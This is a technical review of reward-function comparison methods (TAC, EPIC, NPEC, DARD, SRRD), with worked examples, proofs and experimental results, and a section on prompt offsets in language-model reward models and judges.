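P is the number of pairs the person and the reward order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. A TAC of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means every pair is reversed. Without ties, TAC uses the same scale as the preference check in the Gran Turismo reward search. TAC can also compare two reward functions directly if the second reward's ranking replaces the person's.

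Positive scaling never changes TAC. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in tasks that never end, potential shaping is also guaranteed to leave TAC unchanged if and only if the two members of each pair have the same start-state distribution. This requirement is weaker than ERC's because TAC compares returns only within a pair, so different pairs can have different start-state distributions.

The members of a pair can also be probability distributions over trajectories, which the reward ranks by expected return. In an example from the paper, a car can drive safely for a return of 10, stay parked for 0, or crash for −50. A risky driver who arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9·10 − 0.1·50 = 4. This reward therefore ranks the risky driver above the parked car, but most people would rank the parked car higher. These four options form six pairs.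 The reward's ranking matches most people's on five pairs and differs on one, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

Changing the penalty for a crash shows what a ranking of single trajectories misses.

| Return for a crash | Expected return of the risky driver | TAC on the three single trajectories | TAC with the risky driver included |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| −90 | 0 | 1 | 0.91 |
| −200 | −11 | 1 | 1 |

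All three rewards rank safe driving above parking and parking above crashing, so a comparison of single trajectories gives each of them a perfect score. However, a 10% chance of a crash is worth taking under some of them and not others, depending on how much worse a crash is than staying parked.

The same is true of the insulin task. If the penalty for death were −10⁸ instead of −10¹³, every death would still rank below every survival, and the ranking of single trajectories would not change. But a one-in-a-million risk of death would lower the agent's expected return by 100 instead of 10 million, which could easily change how it treats the patient. Ignoring the size of the returns prevents one outcome from dominating the comparison, but the size also determines how an agent handles risk.

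### Does TAC help people choose rewards?

Muslimani and colleagues tested TAC with 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning. The task was a small grid world in which an agent has to find food and water, and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each participant received 12 trajectories ranked by an expert, then repeatedly judged which of two reward functions better matched the expert's preferences.

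When participants saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. When they also saw each reward's TAC, they did so 93% of the time, and adding a plot of the rankings raised this to 95%. With TAC alone, their average reported workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 (on a scale from 1 to 7). They also took about half as long on average, but this difference was not statistically significant. These times exclude the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

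The study was a favourable test for TAC. Muslimani and colleagues simulated the expert by generating the ranking from the task's own score, and they used the same score to decide which reward trained better agents. One reward was also much better than the other in 11 of the 12 pairs. Agents trained on the better reward averaged between 29 and 52 points, while those trained on the other averaged less than 2.

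TAC is also more reliable with more trajectories. The researchers scored 54 reward functions on samples of different sizes and compared the scores with those from 1,200 trajectories. The rank correlation averaged 0.83 for samples of 12 trajectories, 0.93 for 25 and 0.98 for 100. A correlation of 0.83 means that about 9% of the pairs of reward functions are in the wrong order. Twelve trajectories may therefore be enough to tell a working reward from a broken one, but are less likely to be enough to choose between two good ones.

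In a second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to tune the weights themselves. The reward had eight weights and was for Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which a craft has to land between two flags. This time one of the researchers had judged the trajectories by watching videos. Agents trained on the rewards from the six participants who could see TAC landed on the target 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the five participants who could see only the returns. The participants who saw TAC also reported a workload about 30% lower.

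The difference in landing success was statistically significant, but the groups were very small and results varied widely. The figures for the group without TAC would be the same if one participant's reward had worked perfectly and the other four had failed completely. Even with TAC, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained rewards to maximise TAC. Counting pairs gives a learning algorithm no gradient, so they replaced the count with a smooth function of the difference between the two returns in each pair. Agents trained on rewards learned from 148 of the researcher's judgements landed on the target 70% of the time, compared with 100% for agents trained on Lunar Lander's own reward. The gap could come from too few judgements, from the limits of fitting only an order, or from both.

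### TAC as a substitute for training

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use TAC to evaluate EARS, a method for writing rewards without running the environment. This is useful when trial runs are expensive or dangerous. Two language models, playing a stakeholder and a facilitator, first agree on a few measurable features of the task. EARS then invents trajectories by picking a total for each feature, collects preferences between pairs of them, and fits a weight to each feature.

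The researchers compared each resulting reward with the true one on 500 real trajectories that all began in the same state. In one test, they gave a language model a description like one a careful stakeholder might write. On the insulin task's health-focused reward, asking the model to write the reward directly gave an average TAC of 0.27, while EARS reached 0.85 with the same description. With a much more detailed description based on the true reward's code, direct prompting averaged 0.21. Each figure is an average of only three runs. With the stakeholder's description, direct prompting did better than EARS on one of the two traffic-control rewards.

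Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue against using the rollout method, the usual alternative, for their tasks because training takes a lot of compute and the tasks are too long and complex to compute an optimal policy. They also argue that a trained policy tests only the behaviour the reward ranks highest, whereas TAC tests how the reward ranks all the trajectories. They say TAC is a strong measure of alignment if the trajectories are numerous and diverse enough.

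The last argument also applies to TAC, because an agent looks for the behaviour at the top of the ranking. Suppose a reward ranks 500 trajectories correctly, except that it puts the worst one first. This reverses only 499 of the 124,750 pairs, so TAC is still 0.992, but an agent that maximised this reward would choose the worst trajectory. The rollout method would reveal this if training succeeded.

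The choice of trajectories adds to the problem. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took theirs from a policy at various stages of training on the true reward. Behaviour that only a faulty reward would encourage may therefore never appear in the sample. If it doesn't, TAC can't penalise a reward for ranking it too high.

### Reward models for language models

Reward models that score a language model's answers are a one-step version of the same problem. The prompt x is the start state, the answer y is the only action, and the episode then ends. If the potential after the answer is zero, shaping just subtracts Φ(x) from the score, so it adds an offset that depends only on the prompt:

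r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

The offset raises or lowers all answers to a prompt by the same amount, so it can't change which of them scores highest. Training usually leaves it undetermined. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of preference data, the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that two reward models that differ only by an offset predict the same preferences, because the offset cancels when one option's reward is subtracted from the other's.

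A correlation pooled over many prompts is affected by each prompt's offset. Suppose there are two prompts with two answers each. One reward model gives scores of 1 and 0 to the answers to the first prompt, and 11 and 10 to the answers to the second. Another gives 0 and 1, then 10 and 11. The two models rank the answers in opposite orders for both prompts, but their scores correlate at 0.98 because 99% of the variation is between the prompts. A third model gives 11 and 10, then 1 and 0. It ranks the answers to each prompt in the same order as the first model, but their scores correlate at −0.98. Prompts play the same role here as random start states do in ERC.

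*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes this problem for language models that grade answers. A judge's scores may correlate well with true quality overall because they are higher on easy prompts and lower on hard ones, even though the judge is poor at picking the best answer to a given prompt. Testing a judge for that use requires comparing scores within each prompt, for example by subtracting the prompt's average score before correlating.

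But the offset is harmless only when choosing between answers to the same prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studies the case where a developer scores answers to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring 30% of the whole pool as training data. It tests six open reward models on answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The answers selected using the original scores had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

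The researchers then removed each prompt's offset by subtracting the average score of a separate set of answers to the same prompt. This didn't change the order of answers within each prompt, but the average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The offsets had contained useful information about which prompts had good answers.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained reward models with and without information about each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two model sizes, the model without this information ordered slightly more pairs of answers to the same prompt correctly (76.1% versus 75.3%), but the answers it selected from the whole pool had an average rating 0.12 points lower.

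## How does EPIC compare rewards without counting shaping?

A correlation of step rewards fails on the two-state example because it includes the shaping, which does not affect which policy is better. Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to remove the shaping first. This step, called canonicalisation, replaces each reward function with a canonical reward, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping. EPIC then takes the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards.

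### The canonical reward

The canonical version of a reward R is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ R(S, A, S′)]

The lowercase letters stand for one particular transition. S and S′ are independent random draws from the same distribution over states, A is a random draw from a distribution over actions, and E is the average over these draws. Whoever makes the comparison chooses both distributions.

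A shorthand makes the formula easier to read. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s by a random action and landing in a random state, and let M be the average of m(s) over all states. Then

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ m(s′) − m(s) − γM

Shaping with a potential Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward R(s, a, s′) and γF − Φ(s) to m(s), where F is the average of Φ over states. Subtracting m(s) cancels the −Φ(s), and adding γm(s′) cancels the γΦ(s′). This leaves γ²F − γF, which is the same for every transition and is canceled by the change in −γM. This last step works only because S and S′ have the same distribution, so Φ has the same average over both. A constant c added to every reward also cancels, since it contributes c + γc − c − γc = 0.

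If γ is below 1, the correction is potential shaping with the potential m(s) + γM/(1 − γ), so the canonical reward ranks all policies exactly as R does. In slides for a talk on EPIC, Gleave and colleagues describe the canonical reward as the version of R for which the average reward for leaving any state is zero. Only one version has this property. Two such versions would differ by a shaping term with γF − Φ(s) = 0 in every state. Φ would then be a constant equal to γ times itself, so it would have to be zero.

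In the two-state example, the reward depends only on the agent's start and end states. We give both states equal probability. For R, which is (0, 1, 0, 1), the average rewards for leaving x and y, m(x) and m(y), and the overall average, M, are all 0.5, so the canonical reward is (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). For the shaped version R′, m(x) is −0.4, m(y) is 1.6 and M is 0.6.

| Transition | R′ | + 0.9 m(s′) | − m(s) | − 0.9 M | Canonical reward |
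|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xx | 0 | −0.36 | +0.4 | −0.54 | −0.5 |
| xy | −0.8 | +1.44 | +0.4 | −0.54 | 0.5 |
| yx | 2 | −0.36 | −1.6 | −0.54 | −0.5 |
| yy | 1.2 | +1.44 | −1.6 | −0.54 | 0.5 |

R and R′ have the same canonical reward.

### The distance between two canonical rewards

The EPIC distance is the Pearson distance between C(R_A) and C(R_B) over transitions drawn from a coverage distribution. With equal weight on the four transitions, the pairs from earlier sections compare as follows.

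| Pair | Correlation of step rewards | Correlation of canonical rewards | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and R′ | −0.37 | 1 | 0 |
| R and −R, both shaped with Φ(y) = 10 | 0.99 | −1 | 1 |
| Two copies of R, shaped with Φ(y) = 10 and Φ(y) = −10 | −0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| R and the altered R that gives 0.6 for staying at x | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.30 |

In the first three rows, the step rewards give an answer that has the wrong sign or is nearly the opposite of the right one, and EPIC corrects all three. The disagreement in the last row is real but partial, since the two rewards share an optimal policy but rank some other policies differently. The altered reward's canonical form is (−0.065, 0.065, −0.365, 0.365).

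Every canonical reward in this example has the form (−a, a, −b, b), because the rewards for leaving each state must average zero. Scaling changes the length of the pair (a, b) but not its angle, so the angle alone determines the policy ordering. Van Dongen and Enright (2012), in *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*, show that the Pearson distance is the sine of half the angle between two centred lists of numbers. R has an angle of 45 degrees and the altered reward has an angle of about 80, so the distance between them is the sine of about 17.5 degrees, which is 0.30, as in the table.

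### Why EPIC is a pseudometric

EPIC is a pseudometric because its Pearson distance D is half the root-mean-square distance between the two rewards' canonical values, after each set is rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The mean squared difference between the rescaled values is 1 + 1 − 2ρ, which equals 4D². Root-mean-square distance is symmetric, is zero between a reward and itself, and obeys the triangle inequality, so D has the same properties.

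A reward that consists only of shaping becomes zero everywhere when canonicalized, so it has no variance and its correlation with any other reward is undefined. Skalse and colleagues handle this case in their own family of distances by leaving such a reward at zero instead of rescaling it.

Solo (2019) notes in *Pearson Distance is not a Distance* that researchers in gene-expression analysis and brain imaging often use "Pearson distance" to mean 1 − ρ, which violates the triangle inequality. Multiplying the two rewards by positive numbers leaves the Pearson distance unchanged. Gleave and colleagues require the numbers to be positive, but *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) allows any real numbers, which would put R and −R at distance zero.

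Because EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, researchers can compare candidates with a stand-in that is easier to evaluate than the true reward. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a candidate is 0.20 from the stand-in, the candidate is between 0.15 and 0.25 from the true reward, which means a correlation between about 0.96 and 0.88. Gleave and colleagues suggest using this method for benchmarks.

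"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" also suggests using EPIC when no true reward is available. Researchers could train reward models by several methods and group those that are close together. The paper argues that a larger group is more likely to be correct because more methods arrived at a similar result. The triangle inequality keeps such groups coherent, since two rewards that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other. The argument is weaker if the methods share a source of error, such as the same flawed training data.

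### Estimating the distance from samples

In a small environment, a computer can calculate all these averages exactly. In a large or continuous one, Gleave and colleagues estimate them in four steps:

1. Draw a batch of N transitions from the coverage distribution.
2. Draw a second batch of K state–action pairs from the distributions used for canonicalisation.
3. For each transition in the first batch, estimate m(s) by averaging the reward for leaving s over the K pairs, with each pair supplying the action and the state where the agent lands. Estimate m(s′) the same way, and correct the transition's reward.
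4. Compute the Pearson distance between the two sets of corrected rewards.

The estimate leaves out γM because a constant does not affect a correlation and estimating it would take about K² more reward evaluations. Without this term, the number of reward evaluations is proportional to N times K. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022), which uses EPIC as part of a training objective, also notes that the term is unnecessary in practice.

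Shaping cancels in the estimate even if the second batch is small. A small batch may give a poor estimate of the average potential F, but every transition uses the same pairs, so the error is a constant and doesn't affect the correlation. As long as both rewards are evaluated on the same batches, sampling error affects only the distance between rewards that really differ.

Gleave and colleagues timed EPIC on a simple task in which an agent moves along a line towards a target. They made 25 comparisons among five rewards. With 4,096 samples per batch and three random seeds, this took 17 seconds, and the 95% confidence intervals were at most 0.023 wide. With 32,768 samples per batch and 30 seeds, it took just under two hours, and the widest interval was below 0.006. They estimated that training policies on the five rewards would take about four hours with three seeds.

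### The nearest equivalent reward

Gleave and colleagues also tried a more direct approach, which they call Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC). NPEC searches all the scaled and shaped versions of R_A for the one closest to R_B, instead of converting both rewards to a standard version. The distance is the p-th root of the average of |R_A − R_B|^p over the coverage distribution. With p = 2, this is the root-mean-square difference.

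The distance needs normalising because 100R_B is 100 times as far from the nearest version of R_A as R_B is. Searching over versions of both rewards would not help, because both could shrink towards zero, making every distance zero. NPEC therefore divides by the distance from the all-zero reward to R_B, which measures the part of R_B that shaping alone cannot reproduce. The normalised distance runs from 0 to 1.

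Normalising makes the NPEC distance depend on the order of the two rewards. For example, the distance from the all-zero reward to any reward that is not pure shaping is 1, because the numerator and denominator are equal. The distance in the other direction is 0, because any reward can be scaled down to almost nothing.

Gleave and colleagues prove the asymmetry with a less extreme example, with two states, no discounting and p = 1. The coverage distribution contains only transitions from a state to itself, so the shaping terms are all zero. One reward is (0, 2) and the other is (1, 1), and each has an average size of 1. Halving the first gives (0, 1), which differs from (1, 1) by 0.5 on average, so the distance is 0.5. But every multiple of (1, 1) differs from (0, 2) by at least 1 on average, so the distance in the other direction is 1.

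With p = 2, both distances in this example are 0.71, and NPEC is symmetric except when a reward is pure shaping. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the parts of the two rewards that remain after removing as much of each as shaping can reproduce. NPEC is then √(1 − c²) if c is positive, and 1 otherwise. One drawback is that NPEC assigns distance 1 to both unrelated rewards and exactly opposed rewards, while EPIC assigns them 0.71 and 1, respectively.

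The formula √(1 − c²) also changes very little when the correlation c is near zero. This probably explains why, in a small grid world, the NPEC distances from one reward to the others were all between 0.98 and 1, while the EPIC distances ranged from 0.66 to 1. An EPIC distance of 0.66 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13, for which the formula gives about 0.99.

The main practical problem with NPEC is finding the minimum. In a small environment it can be computed exactly, but in larger ones Gleave and colleagues represented the potential with a neural network and used gradient descent to adjust it together with a scale and a constant. The search converged reliably only if the scale and constant started near their best values, so they first fitted these by least squares. Even then, gradient descent can stop short of the minimum, so both the numerator and the denominator may be too large,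 and their ratio can be too high or too low. In some of the more complex tasks, the estimates exceeded 1, although the true distance is never greater than 1.

NPEC took more than eight hours to make the 25 comparisons on the task with the agent on a line, and its widest confidence interval was 0.32. NPEC estimated a distance of 0.58 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC estimated less than 0.001.

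### A different standard version

Jenner and colleagues propose an alternative to EPIC's canonical reward. They use the smallest reward in each class of shaped versions, measured by L2 norm over the possible transitions, and prove that each class has exactly one such reward. In the two-state example with equal weights, the smallest version of R is about (−0.52, 0.03, −0.03, 0.52), compared with EPIC's (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5).

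The choice of version affects the distance between rewards that are not equivalent. The Pearson distance between R and the altered reward is 0.30 with EPIC's version and 0.37 with the smallest version. NPEC with p = 2 gives 0.68. All three methods give 0 for R and R′ and 1 for R and −R, but the values in between are not comparable across methods.

### Why EPIC ignores the dynamics

Gleave and colleagues illustrate EPIC with several rewards for a 3 × 3 grid. Two of them, Sparse and Dense, look different but have an EPIC distance of 0 because they differ only by rescaling and shaping.

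The EPIC distance between the rewards Path and Cliff is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. If every move goes where the agent intends, the two have the same optimal policy, and the rollout method could wrongly conclude that they are equivalent. Their optimal policies differ if the floor is slippery and the agent sometimes moves in the wrong direction. Under Cliff, the best policy is then to walk along the top row instead of the middle one, accepting a penalty of −1 to avoid the risk of falling into a cliff with a reward of −4. Gleave and colleagues calculated the 0.27 on the grid without slipping, so EPIC detected the difference even where it didn't affect the best policy.

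EPIC can do this because its canonical reward averages over states and actions chosen in advance, not over the states that the environment's dynamics would produce. Gleave and colleagues chose this design because designers usually know the possible states and actions and the discount, but can learn the dynamics only by interacting with the environment, and the dynamics may be different when they deploy the agent. A move that is impossible in training may become possible later, so Gleave and colleagues want its reward to count. Their upper bound on regret also applies to untested environments if the coverage distribution is broad enough.

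EPIC can give a positive distance to two rewards that differ only by S′-redistribution, because their expected rewards would differ if the transition probabilities changed. If the environment never changes, this difference is harmless, but EPIC still counts it. Skalse and colleagues therefore remove S′-redistribution as well, which makes their distances specific to one set of dynamics.

The distributions that replace the dynamics also determine how far an error in one reward value spreads. Shaping cancels whichever distributions are used, but each value of R enters the averages that correct other transitions. Gleave and colleagues prove that if the reward for moving from x to x′ by action u changes by a positive amount λ, the largest resulting change in any correction is

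λ (1 + γ P(x)) P(u) P(x′)

where P is the probability of each state or action under the chosen distributions. With 100 equally likely states, four equally likely actions and γ = 0.9, this is about 0.0025λ. If all the probability is on one state and one action, it can reach 1.9λ. They therefore recommend broad distributions.

But broad distributions cause a problem when one of the rewards is a learned model. Averaging over random next states requires evaluating the model on moves that never occurred in its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that the model's values for these moves, which EPIC includes in the distance, may be inaccurate.

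## Over which transitions should two rewards be compared?

EPIC adjusts each reward using the average reward for moving to a random state, but in most environments nearly all such moves are impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. On a 10 × 10 grid there are 10,000 ordered pairs of cells, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring cell has fewer than 400 moves. A hand-written formula may still give sensible rewards for impossible moves, but a learned model's rewards for them are unreliable.

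Gleave and colleagues include impossible moves because these may become possible elsewhere. The paper accepts this reason when nobody knows the dynamics, but disagrees when the rewards are learned and physics will stay the same. In that case, including impossible moves protects against an unlikely change and almost certainly adds errors to the comparison.

### DARD

The paper's alternative is the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). Like EPIC, it takes the Pearson distance between two canonical rewards, but it computes them differently:

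C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ R(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γ R(S′, A, S″)]

Here, A is a random action, S′ is a state that the agent could reach from s in one step, and S″ is a state that it could reach from s′. A transition model supplies both states. EPIC would instead draw them from all states, regardless of s and s′.

Shaping cancels as follows, where each potential stands for its average:

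| Term | What shaping adds |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| + γ R(s′, A, S″) | γ²Φ(S″) − γΦ(s′) |
| − R(s, A, S′) | −γΦ(S′) + Φ(s) |
| − γ R(S′, A, S″) | −γ²Φ(S″) + γΦ(S′) |

Every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is zero whatever states the model predicts. If two rewards differ only by shaping and scale on all transitions, including impossible ones, even a very poor model will not make them look different.

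For other pairs, the quality of the model matters. DARD has the same problem as EPIC if the model predicts impossible moves, and it may miss a real difference if the model leaves out possible ones. For example, a traffic model trained on ordinary driving might never predict a collision. Two rewards that differ only in how they score collisions could then have a distance of zero, unless the sample of transitions contains collisions.

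The model only has to predict one step ahead, so its errors do not build up over time. But it must cover the whole range of actions, because an agent in training may try any of them. The researchers used an evenly spaced grid of 64 actions in one environment and 16 in another.

### How DARD compares with EPIC on learned rewards

The researchers tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding balls that move around at random. In Reacher, a robot arm has to bring its tip to a target. They measured the distance from the true reward to five others:

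- a shaped version of the true reward
- a reward that equals the shaped version on possible moves and is random noise on impossible ones
- a network trained to predict the shaped reward on possible moves
- a network trained to predict the shaped reward on randomly paired states, as in EPIC
- a network trained on preferences between trajectories, which the researchers simulated from the true returns

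They also trained policies on each reward and scored those policies with the true reward. The table shows distances computed on transitions from a randomly acting agent and averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
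| Noise on impossible moves | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Network, random pairs | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Network, possible moves | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Network, preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

The problem is clearest with the two networks trained to predict the shaped reward. In Bouncing Balls, policies trained on their outputs were equally good, but the networks' EPIC distances from the true reward are 0.014 and 0.690. The larger distance corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.05. The networks differ only in the transitions they were trained on, so the gap must come from the values they assign to impossible moves.

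The noisy reward's distance of 0.642 in Bouncing Balls is the same as its Pearson distance without canonicalisation. This is probably because the noise averages out to about zero, so EPIC's correction is also about zero and the shaping remains.

The evidence that DARD predicts how well policies will do is weaker. In Bouncing Balls, policies trained on every other reward did better than those trained on the true one, so there was little failure to predict. In Reacher, the reward network trained on preferences produced much worse policies than the one trained on possible moves. DARD placed the preference-trained network further from the true reward than the other network, while EPIC placed it slightly nearer. But DARD's distances of 0.064 and 0.050 both correspond to correlations above 0.99, and you couldn't tell from their size that policies trained on one of the rewards would lose more than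 half the return.

The tests also suited DARD. The researchers gave the Bouncing Balls networks features they expected to be unreliable on impossible moves, such as the squared change in the other balls' positions. In Reacher, they lengthened the time between states and added a reward for reaching the target, so neighbouring moves would have clearly different rewards.

They made those changes to Reacher because DARD works badly without such differences. In Point Maze, a task from the EPIC study, each step is short and the reward changes smoothly. For one learned reward, the DARD distance from the true reward was 0.195 with random transitions and 0.480 with expert ones, compared with 0.015 and 0.034 for EPIC. DARD subtracts the average reward of neighbouring moves. If those rewards are 5.00 and 5.01 and the network is typically wrong by 0.02, most of what remains after subtraction is error.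 When the researchers made each step five times as long, the DARD distances fell to 0.016 and 0.048. EPIC also had an advantage in this task because the true reward does not depend on the next state. The network had learned to ignore the next state, so impossible ones did little harm.

Using a neural network as the transition model usually gave nearly the same distances as using the simulator. The exception was Reacher with expert transitions, where the distance for the reward network trained on possible moves fell from 0.184 with the simulator to 0.143 with the model. In those transitions the arm's tip is close to the target, and the model tended to overestimate how far the tip would move. The predicted states were therefore often clearly outside the target, where the reward is easy to predict, so the two rewards looked more alike than they were.

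### Where DARD still uses impossible moves

The last term of DARD's formula is the reward for moving from S′ to S″. The agent can reach S′ from s and S″ from s′, but it may not be able to get from S′ to S″.

An environment with three states, x, y and z, shows the consequences. From x the agent chooses y or z, and then it stays there forever. The reward is 1 for moving from x to y and 0 for every other possible move, so the agent should choose y. Let k be the reward for jumping from z to y, which can never happen. To correct the move from x to y, DARD takes S′ to be y or z with equal probability, and S″ can only be y. Half the time, the last term is therefore k. With a discount of 0.9, the canonical rewards are

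- x to y: 1 − 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5k = 0.5 − 0.45k
- x to z: 0 − 0.5 = −0.5
- staying at y or z: 0

If k is 0, the canonical reward favours y, as it should. If k is 3, the value for y is −0.85 and the canonical reward favours z. Shaping never changes the policy ordering, so DARD's canonical reward is not always a shaped version of the original. EPIC's canonical reward always is when the discount is below 1. The rewards with k = 0 and k = 3 agree on all four possible moves, but their DARD distance over those moves is 0.82, which is larger than the distance between two unrelated rewards.

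*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* acknowledges that the last term can use unrealistic moves, but argues that they are much closer to real ones than EPIC's. This argument is reasonable when one step changes the state only a little. The researchers still think these moves explain why, in Reacher, the network trained on possible moves has a larger DARD distance than the one trained on random pairs.

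Skalse and colleagues also object that DARD has no regret bound, so a small distance does not guarantee that a policy trained on one reward will do well under the other. They add that DARD uses the dynamics but does not remove S′-redistribution.

### When most of the rewards are missing

So far, the reward function could be evaluated on any transition, even if the result was unreliable. But sometimes a researcher has only a log of transitions and their rewards, so the rewards for other transitions are unknown. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* calls this transition sparsity. It can arise because the log is short or because most transitions are impossible. A reward written as a program, such as Eureka's, does not have this problem if the program can run on any transition.

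Missing values can keep EPIC from fully removing shaping. To cancel the −Φ(s) in a shaped reward, EPIC subtracts the average reward for leaving s. If the log contains only a fraction v of the moves in that average, but the estimate still divides by the full number, the subtraction cancels only a fraction v of Φ(s). When v is close to zero, almost all of the shaping remains.

The paper illustrates this with an example that has eight states, one action and a constant reward of 1, plus random shaping with potentials between -20 and 20. A correct method would give a particular transition the same canonical value every time. Over 1,000 simulations, the standard deviation of EPIC's value was 0 with all transitions present, 2.84 with about 33% missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing. DARD varied less because it needs fewer transitions, but its last term often needs transitions that are not in the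 log.

### SRRD

The paper's solution is the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), which adds four terms to the canonical reward:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ R(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γ R(S₃, A, S₄) + γ² R(S₁, A, S₅) − γ R(S₂, A, S₆) + γ R(S₃, A, S₆) − γ² R(S₄, A, S₅)]

The six sets of states come from the log:

- S₁ contains the states that follow s′, and S₅ the states that follow S₁.
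- S₂ contains the non-terminal states that follow s, and S₆ the states that follow S₂.
- S₃ contains all states where a logged transition starts, and S₄ the states that follow them.

The formula's first four terms match DARD's, except that the fourth averages over the whole log. These four terms alone would leave the potentials of S₁, S₂, S₃ and S₄, which the added terms cancel in pairs. For example, γ² R(S₁, A, S₅) cancels the potential of S₁ but introduces one for S₅, and −γ² R(S₄, A, S₅) cancels the potentials of both S₄ and S₅.

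Six of the eight terms use moves that follow the dynamics, so the log is likely to contain many of those moves. The other two terms, from S₃ to S₆ and from S₄ to S₅, may use impossible moves. However, S₃ includes all of S₂ and S₄ includes all of S₁, so the log should contain at least some of the moves these two terms need.

SRRD also avoids part of the problem in the three-state example, because no term in its correction depends on both s and s′. If the task has no terminal states and S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution, the correction is potential shaping plus a constant. In the three-state example, the distributions of S₃ and S₄ differ because the agent never returns to x.

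When every reward in the formula is available, SRRD removes shaping exactly. For incomplete logs, the researchers prove a bound on the relative shaping error, which is the shaping that remains divided by the largest value the canonical reward could have. The bound is M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD, where M is the largest potential and Z is the largest reward before shaping. The proof assumes that the two rewards differ only by shaping, that their logs contain the same transitions, and that almost no moves that follow the dynamics are missing.

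These bounds make SRRD look better than the proof justifies. In the worst case, with a discount near 1, up to about 2M of shaping remains under all three methods. SRRD's bound is lower because six terms of its formula remain in that case, compared with three for DARD and two for EPIC, so the proof divides by 6Z instead of 3Z or 2Z. But a canonical reward with more terms is not necessarily larger, since the terms can cancel. At lower discounts SRRD has a real advantage, because the remaining shaping is scaled by γ for DARD and by γ² for SRRD. The paper cautions that the order of the bounds may not hold in practice.

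The researchers also prove that if S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution, the regret is at most 32K‖R‖₂D/(1 − γ). Here D is the SRRD distance, ‖R‖₂ is the L2 norm of the true reward, and K limits how much more likely any transition is under the optimal policies than under the coverage distribution.

### How SRRD performed

In the first experiment, the researchers took a reward and a shaped version of it, logged transitions from a randomly acting agent separately for each, and measured the distance between the two logs. The correct distance was always zero. They used a 20 × 20 grid and a version of Bouncing Balls, with 1 to 2,000 episodes per log.

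When the agent sometimes jumped to a random state, SRRD came closest to zero at low coverage, generally followed by DARD and then EPIC, and the gap narrowed as the logs grew. When the agent could move only to neighbouring states, the logs never covered more than 10% of the conceivable transitions, however long they were. EPIC then did almost as badly as a Pearson distance without canonicalisation, while SRRD did much better than the others. Dividing by the number of logged moves instead of the full number made the estimates more accurate at low coverage, but SRRD still did best.

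This experiment tests only whether a method recognises equivalent rewards, so even a distance that was always zero would have had a perfect score. The second experiment also tests whether a method can tell different rewards apart. The researchers collected several sets of trajectories from each agent and computed a reward sample for each set. A classifier then had to identify which agent a new sample came from by finding the nearest known samples.

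They did this in seven domains, including StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records. Each domain had one set of manual rewards, such as game scores or hand-written formulas, and three sets that algorithms inferred from the agents' behaviour. The table shows the paper's accuracy figures averaged over the domains.

| Rewards | No canonicalisation | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
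| Manual (7 cases) | 63.9% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 70.9% |
| Inferred from behaviour (21 cases) | 68.4% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 74.5% |

SRRD was the most accurate in 23 of the 28 cases. In the other five, EPIC or DARD beat it by at most 1.1 percentage points. All five involved inferred rewards, which may differ in ways other than potential shaping. SRRD had its largest lead on the manual rewards, to which the researchers had added shaping.

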